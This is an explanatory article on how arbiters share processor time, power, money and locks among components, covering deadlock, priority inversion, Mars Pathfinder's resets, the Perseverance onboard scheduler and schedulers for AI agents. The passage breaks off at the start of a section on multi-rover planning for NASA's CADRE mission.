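# Arbitrating shared resources among autonomous components in one system

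## What is shared, what an arbiter does and how sharing goes wrong

Resource arbitration settles conflicts between parts of one system that use the same resource. The parts may be programs on a computer, instruments on a spacecraft or AI agents sharing one account. The resource may be processor time, electric power, money or the right to change a file. People began to study the problem as a separate subject in the 1960s, when operating systems began to run several programs at the same time on one machine, and much of its vocabulary dates from then.

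A component is a program, device controller, AI agent or other part of a system that decides for itself when to act and what to request. Components are in contention when their combined requests for a resource exceed what is available. An arbiter is anything with the authority to grant, refuse, sequence or withdraw the use of a shared resource.

Arbiters range from small hardware switches to the engineers who write a Mars rover's task list for the day. *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*, by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, describes a switch that decides, one word of data at a time, which processor may use the memory next. Dijkstra also sketched a software arbiter. He gathered all the code that touches shared data into one extra process, the "secretary", which the other processes, the "directors", must call. He liked the metaphor because in real offices, too, it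 is unclear which of the two is in charge. The secretary can keep a caller asleep until its request is safe to serve.

An arbiter has up to four powers. It can admit, delay or refuse a request. It can order the requests it has admitted. It can preempt a component, which means taking a resource away before the component has finished with it. And it can revoke a component's right to the resource, so that the component cannot rejoin the queue.

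Two designs from 2026 use these powers. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) puts a program between a group of AI agents and the company whose language model they call. The program admits a request only while the number in progress is below a ceiling. It sorts waiting tasks by priority and then by expected cost, cheapest first. When an agent uses up its allowance, the program saves the agent's state and stops it. A student project at Arizona State University (2026) does something similar for a rover's power supply. On each pass through its loop, the arbiter calculates a budget from the solar panel's output and the battery's charge. It starts eligible devices one per step and, after a grace period, cuts power to those that are no longer eligible. If a device has a permanent fault, the arbiter disables it and gives its share of the budget to the others.

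Of an arbiter's powers, preemption varies most in how disruptive it is. Taking a processor away from a program causes little disruption, because the system only has to save a few numbers and restore them later. Taking away a magnetic tape is much more disruptive. Where a component would lose the work it has already done, the disruption may be so great that designers rule out preemption.

### Four kinds of resource

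A rule that suits one resource can be useless for another. The survey *Issues in Multiagent Resource Allocation*, by Chevaleyre, Dunne and colleagues, sorts resources by properties such as whether they are divisible, whether several agents can use them at once, and whether use consumes them. Four kinds of resource matter for arbitration.

A stock is a resource that runs down as components use it, such as battery energy or a token budget (the amount of text, counted in word fragments called tokens, that an AI agent may read and write). Whatever one component takes early is unavailable later, so a rule for stocks has to limit total use and usually has to hold some back as a reserve.

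A capacity is a resource that renews continuously, such as power from a generator, processor time, bandwidth, or the number of requests per minute that an AI provider accepts. Unused capacity is lost unless the surplus can be stored, so a rule for capacities limits how much the components draw at any one time.

Real machines often combine the two. According to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the Perseverance rover's nuclear generator produced a steady output of about 110 watts at the start of the mission. Demand during science activities can reach 900 watts. Two batteries cover the difference and recharge when demand falls. An arbiter on such a rover has to limit both the power drawn at any moment, in watts, and the total energy used before the batteries are full again, in watt-hours.

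Some resources can be held by only one component at a time, such as an antenna that has to point in one direction or a file in the middle of an update. Dijkstra uses a simple counter to show why data can need this protection. Adding one to a stored number takes three machine instructions, which read the number, add one and write the result back. If two programs both read 7 before either has written, both write 8, and one of the two events goes uncounted. The usual remedy is a lock, a marker that one program holds while the others wait. Rules for such resources have to set who goes next and how long a holder may keep the resource. Whether a resource needs exclusive access can depend on its use, since any number of programs can read a file at once if none of them is changing it.

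A permission is the right to do something, such as delete a file, spend from an account or fire a thruster. Using a permission does not use it up, and giving it to a second component does not take it away from the first. Problems come from the combined actions of the components that hold it, so a rule for permissions has to specify who may act, on what, and until when.

### Deadlock, starvation and overload

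Deadlock is a standstill in which each component holds something another one is waiting for. The standard example is the dining philosophers problem, which Dijkstra devised in 1965. Loyola Marymount University's *Dining Philosophers* credits its present form to the British computer scientist Tony Hoare. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher who becomes hungry needs both the left and right forks to eat. The obvious program has each philosopher take the left fork, then the right one, eat, and put both back. This works until all five become hungry at the same moment. Each then takes the left fork, finds the right one gone, and waits forever. The problem is still in use, and *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) puts language-model agents in the role of the philosophers.

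In the dining philosophers problem, no philosopher needs more forks than the table has. *System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) makes the same point about computer tasks, which can block one another permanently even though none needs more than the system's total resources. The paper lists four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur.

1. Mutual exclusion: components claim exclusive control of the resources they need.
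2. Hold and wait: components keep what they already have while they wait for more. (The 1971 name was "wait for"; University of Illinois Chicago's *Deadlocks* uses today's name.)
3. No preemption: nothing can take a resource from its holder until the holder has finished with it.
4. Circular wait: there is a ring of components in which each holds something that the next one is requesting.

A deadlock needs all four conditions, so a designer can prevent it by removing any one of them. A second set of forks at the table would remove mutual exclusion, but real systems can seldom do the equivalent. For example, two programs cannot safely update one file at the same time.

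Hold and wait disappears if every philosopher must pick up both forks at once or neither. Coffman and colleagues note that a component then holds resources long before it needs them, leaving them idle.

To remove the third condition, a philosopher who cannot get the right fork has to put the left one back and try again. This works well for resources whose state is easy to save, like a processor, but badly for a drill partway through a hole. It also fails if all five philosophers keep putting down their forks and picking them up again in step, because nobody eats. Dijkstra called this kind of endless yielding "After you"-"After you" blocking, and in his work on exclusive access he rejected any scheme that allowed it, however improbable it was.

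Numbering the forks 0 to 4 and requiring each philosopher to take the lower-numbered fork first prevents circular wait. Four philosophers still start with the fork on their left. The fifth sits between forks 4 and 0 and must start with fork 0, on the right, so the five can't all end up waiting for each other in a circle. In another note, Dijkstra called such a fixed ordering ugly because the order is arbitrary, and accepted it only where waits are very rare and very short.

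An arbiter can also avoid deadlock while leaving all four conditions in place, if every component declares in advance the most it will ever need. Before granting a request, the arbiter checks that some order would remain in which every component could finish, even if each went on to ask for its full maximum. If there is no such order, the request waits. Coffman and colleagues point out that this check also delays some requests that would have done no harm, leaving the resource idle in the meantime.

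A system free of deadlock can still allow starvation, in which a component waits without limit because others are always served first. In Dijkstra's solution to the dining philosophers problem, a philosopher registers as hungry and starts eating only when neither neighbour is eating. This prevents deadlock, but the two neighbours can take turns so that one of them is always eating, and the philosopher between them starves. Dijkstra thought it highly improbable that anyone could accept such a solution, and suggested adding a "very hungry" state with corresponding rules. A related fault is priority inversion, in which less urgent components delay an urgent one because one of them holds something the urgent one needs.

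Overload is a simpler failure, in which joint demand exceeds capacity and either work is rejected or the resource itself fails. On 15 April 2026, Agyemang and colleagues started eleven AI coding agents at once on one account with one provider. Three failed, two from broken connections and one from a server error, after each had used about 45,000 tokens. The provider had enough capacity to serve all eleven one after another. The researchers think that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures. They did not establish this by rerunning the incident, but their later tests against a simulated provider are consistent with it. In the ten-agent test, every agent failed without coordination, while one in ten failed under their scheduler. A cap on simultaneous requests was not enough by itself. In a replay of the incident with only the cap in place, about 82 percent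 of the agents still failed because nothing retried a request after a temporary error.

### A probe with 100 watts

These problems appear together in an invented example. A space probe can draw at most 100 watts during the next 60 minutes, and four components have work to do in that time.

| Component | Power | Time needed | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | 40 W | 30 minutes | any time in the hour |
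| Radio | 50 W | 15 minutes | from minute 30 to minute 45 |
| Drill | 60 W | 20 minutes | unbroken |
| Camera | 30 W | 20 minutes | unbroken |

If the heater, the drill and the camera all start at minute 0, they draw 130 watts together and trip the supply. Any two could have run together, since the heater and drill draw exactly 100 watts, the drill and camera 90, and the heater and camera 70. So each component could have checked its draw against any one of the others and found no problem.

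The supply can deliver 100 watt-hours in the hour, and the four jobs need only 62.5. In one workable timetable, the heater and the drill start at minute 0. At minute 20 the drill stops and the camera starts, which lowers the draw to 70 watts. At minute 30 the heater stops and the radio starts, which raises it to 80 watts. The camera finishes at minute 40 and the radio at minute 45, leaving the last 15 minutes free.

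In the example, an arbiter can also fail in a less visible way, by keeping the probe within its power limit but still losing a job. The drill and the radio cannot run together because they would need 110 watts, and the 15 minutes left after the radio finishes are too short for the drill. The drill must therefore start by minute 10 or not at all. Suppose the heater and the camera start first, and the arbiter correctly refuses the drill because the total would reach 130 watts. When the camera finishes at minute 20, there is enough power for the drill, with the total at exactly 100 watts. But the radio is due ten minutes later, so either the drill stops halfway or the radio misses its slot.

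The 100-watt limit is invented, but the Perseverance rover has a limit of the same type. According to slides from JPL, its planning software projects the rover's power draw over the coming schedule and compares it with a set maximum in watts. The software does the same for the number of command sequences running at once, and it tracks whether the rover will be awake or asleep.

### Four views and three aims

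There are four main ways to settle such conflicts. The first is to rank the components and let the more important one win when two conflict. The second is to collect all the demands beforehand and make one plan that fits them all. The third is to divide the resource into shares, or put a price on it, and let each component use what it gets as it likes. The fourth is to have no arbiter and let the components settle conflicts among themselves through fixed rules, messages or bargaining.

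Choosing between them is hard because people want arbitration to keep the whole system safe, keep the resource fully used, and treat each component fairly.

On Mars rovers, keeping operations safe has often meant leaving resources unused. Engineers traditionally gave a rover fixed start times and padded the time allowed for each activity, so that overruns would disrupt fewer than one plan in a hundred. Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*, cite a study of the older Curiosity rover in which blocks of commands finished on average more than 20 percent early. The rover then stayed awake, using energy, until the next fixed start. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, lists such margins as one reason vehicle resources go unused. Curiosity's engineers also used to run most tasks one at a time. According to JPL's *Marking 13 Years on Mars,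 NASA's Curiosity Picks Up New Skills* (2025), they began in 2021 to study which tasks the rover could safely combine, and it can now communicate with an orbiter while it drives, moves its arm or takes pictures. The rover had the capacity to do this for years before the team did the testing that made it safe.

Full use and fairness conflict when several owners share one machine. In their survey, Chevaleyre and colleagues describe an Earth-observation satellite whose funders each request pictures. The satellite could satisfy any one request, but often can't satisfy all of them in one day. Its operators must not leave it underused, and each funder should get a return in proportion to what it paid. Suppose two funders paid the same amount, and the operators must choose between two programmes for the day. The first is worth 10 points to one funder and 2 to the other, while the second is worth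 6 and 5. The first has the higher total, 12 against 11, but a rule that makes the worst-off funder as well off as possible selects the second. Chevaleyre and colleagues favour a rule of this kind for the satellite, after putting the funders' scores on a common scale.

Safety can also override fairness. The Arizona State University rover enters a survival mode when its battery charge falls below 8 percent, and a device whose tier is not eligible in that mode stays off even if it was next in line.

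## Rank the components by priority

In survival mode, the Arizona State University rover uses a fixed ranking to decide which devices may stay on. A fixed ranking can also settle every conflict in a system.

The arbiter only has to find the highest-ranked component that is ready, without forecasting how long a job will take or what requests will arrive later. According to *Real-Time Aware IP-Networking for Resource-Constrained Embedded Devices* (2024), a processor can find that component in constant time with a few machine instructions, provided there are no more ranks than bits in a machine word. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) describes fixed priority as by far the most popular method for real-time work, since operating systems from the smallest kernels to Windows and Linux all support it. Linux has 99 such ranks, as *Scheduling Analysis of UAV Flight Control Workloads on PREEMPT_RT Linux*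 (2026) explains.

For a spacecraft or an aircraft, a more important advantage of ranking is that, under the right conditions, engineers can prove before it flies that every component will meet its deadlines.

### Proving that deadlines hold

Real-time engineers call a component that runs on a processor a task. Under preemptive fixed-priority scheduling, every task has a permanent rank. When a task that outranks the running one becomes ready, the scheduler immediately interrupts the running task and resumes it once no higher-ranked task is ready.

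Liu and Layland, in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment* (1973), worked out how heavily such tasks can load a processor without missing a deadline. In their model, each task repeats at a fixed interval, its period T, and needs the processor for a time C in each period, so it uses a fraction C/T of the processor. They proved that the best fixed ranking puts tasks with shorter periods higher: if any fixed ranking meets every deadline, this one does too. They then proved that n tasks ranked this way always meet their deadlines if

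C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ ≤ n(2^(1/n) − 1).

The right-hand side is about 0.83 for two tasks and 0.78 for three, and it falls towards 0.69 as the number of tasks grows. Three tasks that together use less than about 78 percent of the processor are therefore safe, whatever their periods.

An example with two tasks shows why the limit is below 100 percent. Suppose a fast task needs 41 milliseconds in every 100, and a slow one needs 59 in every 141. Together they use 83 percent of the processor. If both become ready at the same moment, the fast task runs until 41 ms and the slow one finishes at 100 ms. The fast task is then ready again and runs until 141 ms, which is the slow task's deadline. If the slow task needed one millisecond more, it would miss that deadline, even though the processor has idle time later. Liu and Layland proved that a simultaneous start is the worst case for the lowest-ranked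 task, so a designer needs to check only that case.

They also found that a system can use the whole processor if it gives up fixed ranks and always runs the task with the nearest deadline. For example, three tasks might have periods of 3, 4 and 5 units, with the first two needing 1 unit each per period. Under fixed ranks, the third can have only 1 unit per period, for a total load of 78.3 percent. Under the nearest-deadline rule, it can have just over 2, which brings the load to 100 percent. Linux supports this rule as well, but in 2015 *Real-Time scheduling* still described it as less widespread than fixed ranks.

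The proof for fixed ranks assumes that:

- tasks repeat at constant intervals;
- each task has to finish before its own next request;
- tasks do not depend on one another;
- run times are constant;
- irregular work, such as recovery from a failure, has no hard deadline.

Liu and Layland thought the constant intervals and run times were perhaps the most important of these assumptions and the least defensible. When these vary, a designer can still calculate with the shortest interval and the longest run time, but the processor may then be idle much of the time. *Real-Time Aware IP-Networking for Resource-Constrained Embedded Devices* notes that this happens in practice because engineers' estimates of the longest run time are loose.

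The ranking in the proof also depends on how often each task runs, not how important it is, so a task that checks for fire once a minute would rank near the bottom. That does no harm while the total load stays under the bound, but in an overload the lowest-ranked tasks lose their time first. An engineer who moves the fire check to the top has to redo the calculation for the new order.

Ranking gives weaker assurance on the 100-watt probe, where each job runs once and the drill can't stop halfway. Suppose the radio ranks highest because its slot is fixed, and the arbiter starts whatever fits within the limit, in order of rank. Of the six ways to rank the heater, the drill and the camera below the radio, four get all the jobs done. The two that put the drill last do not, because the drill starts too late to finish before the radio takes its power at minute 30. The operators may have good reasons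 to rank the drill last, and they can't tell from the ranking alone that it won't finish. To avoid this, an arbiter has to look ahead to minute 30, as the Perseverance rover's onboard scheduler can when it places activities into a plan in priority order.

### When a low rank holds up a high one

Liu and Layland assumed that tasks don't depend on one another, and locks break that assumption. Suppose a low-ranked task takes a lock at 0 ms and needs it for 3 ms of processor time. A high-ranked task requests the same lock at 1 ms. A medium-ranked task that needs no lock arrives at 2 ms and runs for 50 ms.

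| Time | Plain ranking | With priority inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Low takes the lock | Low takes the lock |
| 1 ms | High asks for the lock and waits; low continues | High asks for the lock and waits; low continues at high's rank |
| 2 ms | Medium arrives and preempts low | Medium arrives and has to wait |
| 3 ms | Medium is still running | Low releases the lock and high takes it |
| 52 ms | Medium finishes and low resumes | – |
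| 53 ms | Low releases the lock and high takes it | – |
| High's wait | 52 ms | 2 ms |

Two milliseconds of the wait are unavoidable, because the low-priority task is partway through a change to shared data. The other 50 come from a medium-priority task that doesn't need the lock. If more medium-priority tasks keep arriving, the wait has no upper limit. This is priority inversion, which Butler Lampson and David Redell described in 1980.

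Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky (1990), in *Priority Inheritance Protocols*, analysed two remedies. The simpler one is priority inheritance. While a task holds a lock that a higher-ranked task is waiting for, it runs at the waiting task's rank, and it drops back when it releases the lock. The rule also applies along chains. If a low-ranked task blocks a medium-ranked one, which in turn blocks a high-ranked one, the low-ranked task runs at the high rank.

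Inheritance limits how long a high-ranked task waits, but the wait can still be long if the task needs several locks and a different lower-ranked task holds each one, because it must wait for each of those tasks in turn. Inheritance also doesn't prevent deadlock. Suppose a low-ranked task holds lock A when a high-ranked task preempts it and takes lock B. The high-ranked task then requests A and waits. The low-ranked task resumes at the inherited rank and requests B, and neither can continue.

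The other remedy, the priority ceiling protocol, does prevent deadlock. Each lock has a ceiling, which is the rank of the highest task that may ever use it. A task may take a free lock only if its rank is above the ceilings of all locks held by other tasks. Otherwise it waits, and the task blocking it inherits its rank. In the example, both locks have the high task's rank as their ceiling. When the high task requests B while the low task holds A, its rank only equals A's ceiling, so the arbiter refuses the request even though B is free. The low task then takes B, finishes with both locks and releases them, and the high task goes ahead.

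Sha and colleagues proved that no circular wait can form under this rule. They also proved that a task waits for at most one lower-ranked task to finish with its locks, provided the waiting task doesn't suspend itself partway through. However, someone has to know in advance which tasks will use which locks, and a task must sometimes wait when no deadlock would have followed. Coffman and colleagues had noted much the same drawbacks in schemes where components declare their maximum needs beforehand.

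Because the longest wait now has a known limit, Sha and colleagues can add it to a task's run time and check whether the task still meets its deadline. In one of their examples, three tasks need 40 ms of processor time every 100 ms, 40 ms every 150 ms and 100 ms every 350 ms. The first may have to wait up to 20 ms for a lower-ranked task, and the second up to 30 ms. Together the tasks use 95 percent of the processor, well above Liu and Layland's 78 percent bound, yet a more exact test shows that all three always meet their deadlines. The bound is a quick guarantee for any three independent tasks, and a particular set can often exceed it and still meet its deadlines.

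### Mars Pathfinder

NASA's Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997, and within days of starting work on the surface its computer began resetting itself. Reeves (1997), who led the spacecraft's software team, described the fault first-hand in *What really happened on Mars?*.

A single processor controlled the spacecraft. Eight times a second, it exchanged data with instruments and other hardware over a shared data line. In each cycle, a task called bc_dist distributed the data that had just come in, and then another task, bc_sched, set up the next exchange. Apart from one operating system task, bc_sched had the highest priority, followed by a task for entry and landing and then bc_dist. The task for the weather instrument, ASI/MET, ranked far below them, with several medium-priority tasks in between.

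Most tasks read their data from shared memory, but ASI/MET received its data through a pipe, a channel for messages between tasks. To wait for a message, a task called the VxWorks operating system's select() function, which used a lock to protect its list of what to wait for.

On Mars, ASI/MET had called select() and was releasing this lock when medium-ranked tasks preempted it. Then bc_dist started, tried to send new weather data through the pipe, and had to wait for the same lock. More medium-ranked tasks ran, so ASI/MET could not finish releasing it. When bc_sched woke to prepare the next cycle, it made its routine check that bc_dist had finished. Because bc_dist had not, the software treated this as a missed hard deadline and reset the computer.

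The reset restarted all the hardware and software and cancelled the commands still running. It did not erase data already collected, but it delayed the rest of the day's activities until the next day.

Reeves's team repeatedly ran the same activities in the laboratory with a tool that recorded the operating system's actions. They could use it without changing the software because they had deliberately left the tool in the flight version. Two years later, Reeves wrote in *Priority Inversion* that the team had reproduced the failure, diagnosed it and identified the likely fix in less than 18 hours.

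The fix was to switch on priority inheritance for the lock, an option VxWorks already had. But the option was a global setting, so the change would affect every lock select() created. Wind River, the company behind VxWorks, had left it off by default for speed, and Reeves's team didn't know whether turning it on would slow the system or change how select() behaved. Wind River's engineers concluded that the slowdown would be minimal and that select() would behave as before as long as only one task waited on any one channel, which was true on Pathfinder. After extensive tests, the team sent the change to Mars, and it fixed the problem.

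The fault had appeared before landing, but the team could not reproduce it and gave it a lower priority than the landing software. Their tests before launch covered data rates and science activity up to the highest levels they expected. Both were higher on Mars, which gave the medium-ranked tasks more work. Reeves defended the decision by arguing that the spacecraft could recover from resets, and the team had tested it through several in a row for the descent through the atmosphere.

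Many people know the story from *Mars Rover Experience with Threads* (Jones, 1997), an email written after a talk by David Wilner, Wind River's chief technical officer. It gets the inversion right but differs from Reeves on much of the rest. In Jones's version, the lock guarded a shared memory area called the "information bus", one long communications task caused the delay, and a watchdog timer triggered the resets, which lost data. Jones also wrote that engineers had decided against inheritance to save time, and that they fixed the fault by sending a short program to a C-language interpreter they had luckily left on board. Reeves wrote that the team had used inheritance in several other places but had missed this one, and that they installed the fix with their own patching software. He took some of the blame for the confusion, because Wilner had asked him about the fault before the talk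 and he had answered incorrectly from memory after failing to find his notes.

### The dispute over priority inheritance

Pathfinder made priority inheritance famous, but Yodaiken (2004) argued in *Against priority inheritance* that the method is incompatible with reliable real-time design. His company made RTLinux, whose core did not use it.

Yodaiken's main objection is that when locks are taken inside other locks, a high-ranked task may have to wait for a chain of holders, and adding one apparently unrelated task can lengthen the chain. He also pointed out that inheritance needs a single identifiable holder to promote, and many things that tasks wait for don't have one. If a task is waiting for data from a pipe, for example, the system often can't tell which task will supply it. For a short operation, he argued, forbidding preemption until the operation ends is quicker than blocking one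 task, passing its rank down, restarting the other and then switching back.

He also found a mistake in the rule that Sha and colleagues had published with a proof. Under that rule, a task that releases a lock returns to the rank it held before taking that lock. Suppose a low-ranked task takes lock A and then lock B, and a high-ranked task then starts waiting for A. When the low-ranked task releases B, it returns to its original low rank even though the high-ranked task is still waiting for A. Medium-ranked tasks can then preempt it again. *Priority Inheritance Protocol Proved Correct* (Zhang, Urban and Wu, 2012) confirmed the error and gave a computer-checked proof for a corrected rule, in which a task keeps the highest rank among all the tasks still waiting for it. The proof covers a single processor and leaves the programmer to prevent deadlock.

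Yodaiken prefers to avoid the conflict through design. Programmers can keep operations on shared data very short, or provide enough spare buffers that no task has to wait. For longer operations, he suggests a server task that collects requests and serves them in order of priority, much like Dijkstra's secretary.

Locke (2002), in *Priority Inheritance*, had already replied to an earlier version of the paper. Locke was an executive at TimeSys, which sold a competing real-time Linux. He accepted most of the technical points but said they showed only that engineers can misuse inheritance. He argued that most performance-critical software has few nested locks, and that inheritance need not add overhead when no two tasks want the same lock. He compared forbidding preemption, which stops everything else on the processor, to turning every traffic light in a city red so that one car can cross.

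Locke also compared inheritance with ceilings as industry uses them. The original ceiling protocol is demanding to implement, and he said no commercial operating system offered it. The common version raises a task to the lock's ceiling as soon as it takes the lock. In the timeline above, this also makes the high task wait 2 ms. But if the high task never arrived, the medium task would still wait from 2 ms to 3 ms for no benefit. Under inheritance, it could start at once. The common version also requires someone to work out every ceiling in advance.

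Locke reported a test on a heavily loaded computer in which switching on inheritance inside the operating system reduced the largest timing error of a repeating task from 76,492 microseconds to 52. The result is strong evidence against leaving inversion untreated. But the test compared inheritance only with its absence, so it doesn't address Yodaiken's claim that other remedies are better. The two men disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Both thought it best to avoid locks altogether and wanted engineers to analyse critical systems in advance. Inheritance is most useful where nobody can complete that analysis, as in a large operating system that runs other people's programs.

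Priority inheritance is less effective on multiple processors. Brandenburg and Bastoni explain in *The Case for Migratory Priority Inheritance in Linux* that, on one processor, inheritance limits the delay to one stretch of work per lock. That guarantee fails on machines where some tasks may run only on certain processors, because a rank that is the highest on one processor may be too low on another to get the lock's holder running.

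Linux developers are still working on the problem. Corbet (2025) reported that Linux had inheritance for its real-time tasks and that developers had spent several years on an alternative called proxy execution, in which the scheduler runs the lock's holder in place of the waiting task. *Bringing Proxy Execution's benefits to Userland / Futexes* (Stultz and Souhlal, 2026), a proposal for a Linux conference in October 2026, described a growing number of cases among ordinary programs. A background task under a strict limit takes an important lock and then hardly gets to run, so the important tasks all wait. The delays end because Linux gives every ordinary task some time, but they can be substantial.

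### Starvation, and a scheduler for AI agents

Strict ranking can also starve the lowest-ranked components if higher-ranked work always occupies the resource. Tasks that have passed a deadline test like Liu and Layland's cannot starve, because the test covers the lowest rank too. Starvation is a risk when nobody knows the total demand in advance.

The usual remedy for long waits is to raise the rank of components that have waited a long time, as Dijkstra proposed with his "very hungry" philosophers. If a job starts 20 ranks below the top and gains one rank for every 10 seconds of waiting, it reaches the top after 200 seconds. This weakens the ranking, because a long-delayed background job can hold up an urgent one.

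*AgentRM* (She, 2026) applies these ideas to AI agents. The shared resource is a fixed number of "lanes", or slots in which an agent can process a message and reply. The paper reports failures collected from the public issue trackers of six agent systems. In one case, background tasks filled every lane and a user's message waited more than six hours. In another, agents that had finished their work kept their lanes for over 11 minutes.

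AgentRM sorts turns into three queues: users' messages, work that agents hand to other agents, and background jobs. Turns start in the top queue and move down as they use more time and resources, so short ones can finish quickly without anyone predicting their length. The scheduler periodically moves long-running turns back up to prevent starvation. Every five seconds it also checks for hung turns that have held a lane for more than 30 seconds. It retries those turns and ends any that fail again, which frees their lanes.

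She tested the design in simulation against simpler schedulers. The table gives the delay that 95 percent of turns stayed within.

| Scenario | First come, first served | Plain priority queue | AgentRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: 27 turns, 5% hang | 70 s | 70 s | 4 s |
| High load: 280 turns, 10% hang | 640 s | 659 s | 323 s |
| Burst: 30 turns in 3 seconds, 8% hang | 50 s | 52 s | 47 s |
| Faulty: 63 turns, 30% hang | 563 s | 563 s | 78 s |
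| Changing fault rate: 149 turns, 5–40% hang | 90 s | 93 s | 43 s |

On this measure, the plain priority queue did no better than first come, first served in any scenario. It decides which waiting turn goes next but does nothing about a hung turn that occupies a lane. AgentRM's gains were largest where hung turns had done the most damage. It made little difference in the burst scenario, where one hung turn held its lane for only 34 seconds. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from removing hung turns rather than from the three queues. Testing the removal alone would have settled this, but the paper did not do so.

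The paper's summary is more favourable than some of its data. According to the summary, AgentRM cut delays by 86 percent, raised throughput by 168 percent and eliminated stuck turns. Those percentages match the faulty scenario, but under high load, delays fell by about half, throughput rose by 68 percent, and seven of 29 stuck turns remained. By She's count, no turns starved under AgentRM at high load, compared with 220 under the plain priority queue. However, 269 of the 280 turns waited more than 30 seconds, compared with 238 under the plain queue.

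All these figures also depend on the simulation's assumption that a hung turn has a 50 percent chance of succeeding when the scheduler retries it. If real agents hang for persistent reasons, such as a service that stays down, AgentRM would rescue fewer turns and have to end more.

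## Plan all demands together in advance

An arbiter that follows a ranking settles conflicts as they arise, so it may give away power that a later job needs. A planner collects every request, a forecast of how much of the resource will be available, and a list of which jobs depend on which, then produces a timetable before any job starts. The argument for planning is that some sets of jobs fit together only in certain arrangements, which an arbiter can miss if it considers one request at a time.

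*Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Chien and colleagues, 2019) gives examples from spacecraft. A space telescope may be unable to point at its target while its antenna points at Earth. People on the ground usually settle such conflicts by merging the scientists' and engineers' goals into one timed list of commands. Some conflicts are harder to spot because the components don't need the same thing. When a repair spacecraft moves its robotic arm, the movement changes how the whole craft turns. If the program that controls the craft's orientation still uses the old figures, it may turn the craft too much or too little, and the craft could hit the one it came to fix. Ranking the arm above or below the orientation program would not help, because the program needs information about the arm's next movement.

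Amini and colleagues describe the task network, a form of input that gives a planner this information. Each task is a command with the conditions it needs and the changes it will cause. The planner can then link tasks so that, for example, heating a joint comes before the movement that needs it warm.

### Placing the probe's four jobs

The simplest planner takes the jobs in a fixed order and gives each one the earliest start that fits around the jobs already in the plan. On the 100-watt probe, every job fits if the order is heater, radio, drill, camera. If the camera comes before the drill, no start time works for the drill. The table shows the minutes in which each job runs.

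| Job | Drill placed before camera | Camera placed before drill | Another plan that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | 0–30 | 0–30 | 20–50 |
| Radio | 30–45 | 30–45 | 30–45 |
| Drill | 0–20 | no room | 0–20 |
| Camera | 20–40 | 0–20 | 0–20 |

When the camera runs from minute 0 to minute 20, the drill can't get its 60 watts for 20 unbroken minutes. Eight of the 24 possible orders fail, the ones that put the drill after both the heater and the camera. An arbiter that ranks jobs while they run has the same trouble with the drill. But the planner finds the problem before minute 0, so the probe doesn't start a hole it can't finish, and the operators have time to change the order.

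A joint search goes further because it can change any placement it has already made. When the drill doesn't fit, the search can remove the camera, put the drill at 0 to 20 and put the camera back at 20 to 40. It could also leave the camera where it is and move the heater, as in the last column of the table. If jobs start on whole minutes and the heater runs without a break, there are 52,111 possible timetables, and 1,727 of them stay within 100 watts. A computer can check every timetable for a problem this small.

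### The Mars 2020 scheduler

Perseverance's onboard planner places activities one at a time, much like the simple planner above, but under many more constraints. In *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020) list the planner's inputs for each activity, including its priority, its predicted duration, the windows in which it may start, and any other activities that must succeed first. The inputs also include any equipment the activity needs exclusively, such as the arm, and two activities that need the same item can't overlap. Some activities require the rover to be in a particular state, for example with the drill stowed.

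The scheduler starts with the highest-priority activity. It works out when the activity could run under each constraint and keeps only the times that satisfy every constraint. Within those times, it looks for a start time that the rover's energy supply allows. The battery must never fall below a minimum charge, and the combined peak power must stay under a maximum. If no start time meets both limits, the scheduler leaves the activity out.

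Much of the rover's energy goes into preparing parts for use. Many parts have to be warm before and during use, so the scheduler adds the heating itself and allows more time for it when Mars is colder. It schedules an activity only if the heating also fits. In one example plan from Agrawal and colleagues, preheating for a drive and for the arm used about 394 watt-hours, which is more than three hours' output from the rover's generator. The next largest item used 19 watt-hours. The scheduler also has to plan when the rover sleeps. An awake rover uses more power than the generator supplies, even when idle, so the battery recharges only during sleep.

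Within one run, the scheduler never moves or removes an activity it has placed. Its designers ruled out backtracking (undoing placements to try others) because the rover's computer is so slow. Agrawal and colleagues put its processor at less than a thousandth of the speed of a 2016 Intel desktop chip, and the scheduler gets only part of that. Even without backtracking, they conservatively estimated 60 seconds for a run. The team's scheduler on Earth deliberately has the same limitation so that people can learn how the one on Mars will behave.

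The priorities are first set by rules of thumb, and a "squeaky wheel" method then adjusts them to recover some of the lost search. Such methods move a job that failed to fit up the order and run the scheduler again. On the probe, the drill would move ahead of the camera and the second run would succeed.

A scheduler that never reverses a decision is also easier to explain. Science planners consider every activity they submit mandatory, so they want to know why one is missing. A companion tool called Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with only some of the higher-priority activities in the plan to narrow down the point where the missing one stops fitting. On the probe, it would find that the drill still fits after the heater and the radio are scheduled, but not after the camera is added. It then reports which constraints clash. Finding them could require checking every combination of constraints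 in the worst case, but Agrawal and colleagues found that clashes in realistic plans never involved more than three.

The planner took seven years to enter service. According to JPL, development began in 2016 and the test campaign in October 2021. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) reports that the planner entered primary operations on 5 October 2023, and JPL engineers still listed it as in operational use in 2025. Shortly before it entered service, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* forecast energy savings of up to 20 percent, and driving and arm campaigns that would take 25 percent fewer days. The energy figure given in 2025 was lower, at just over 10 percent for a given campaign. Both energy figures are estimates of what the planner could save, not measured results.

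### One plan for several rovers

A single rover's planner can read all of the rover's sensors, but planning is harder when the components are separate machines linked by unreliable radio. NASA's CADRE mission (Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration) will send three small rovers and a base station to the Reiner Gamma region of the Moon. The rovers are to map an area with their cameras, then drive in formation while their radars probe the ground. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team elects one member to plan for all of them.

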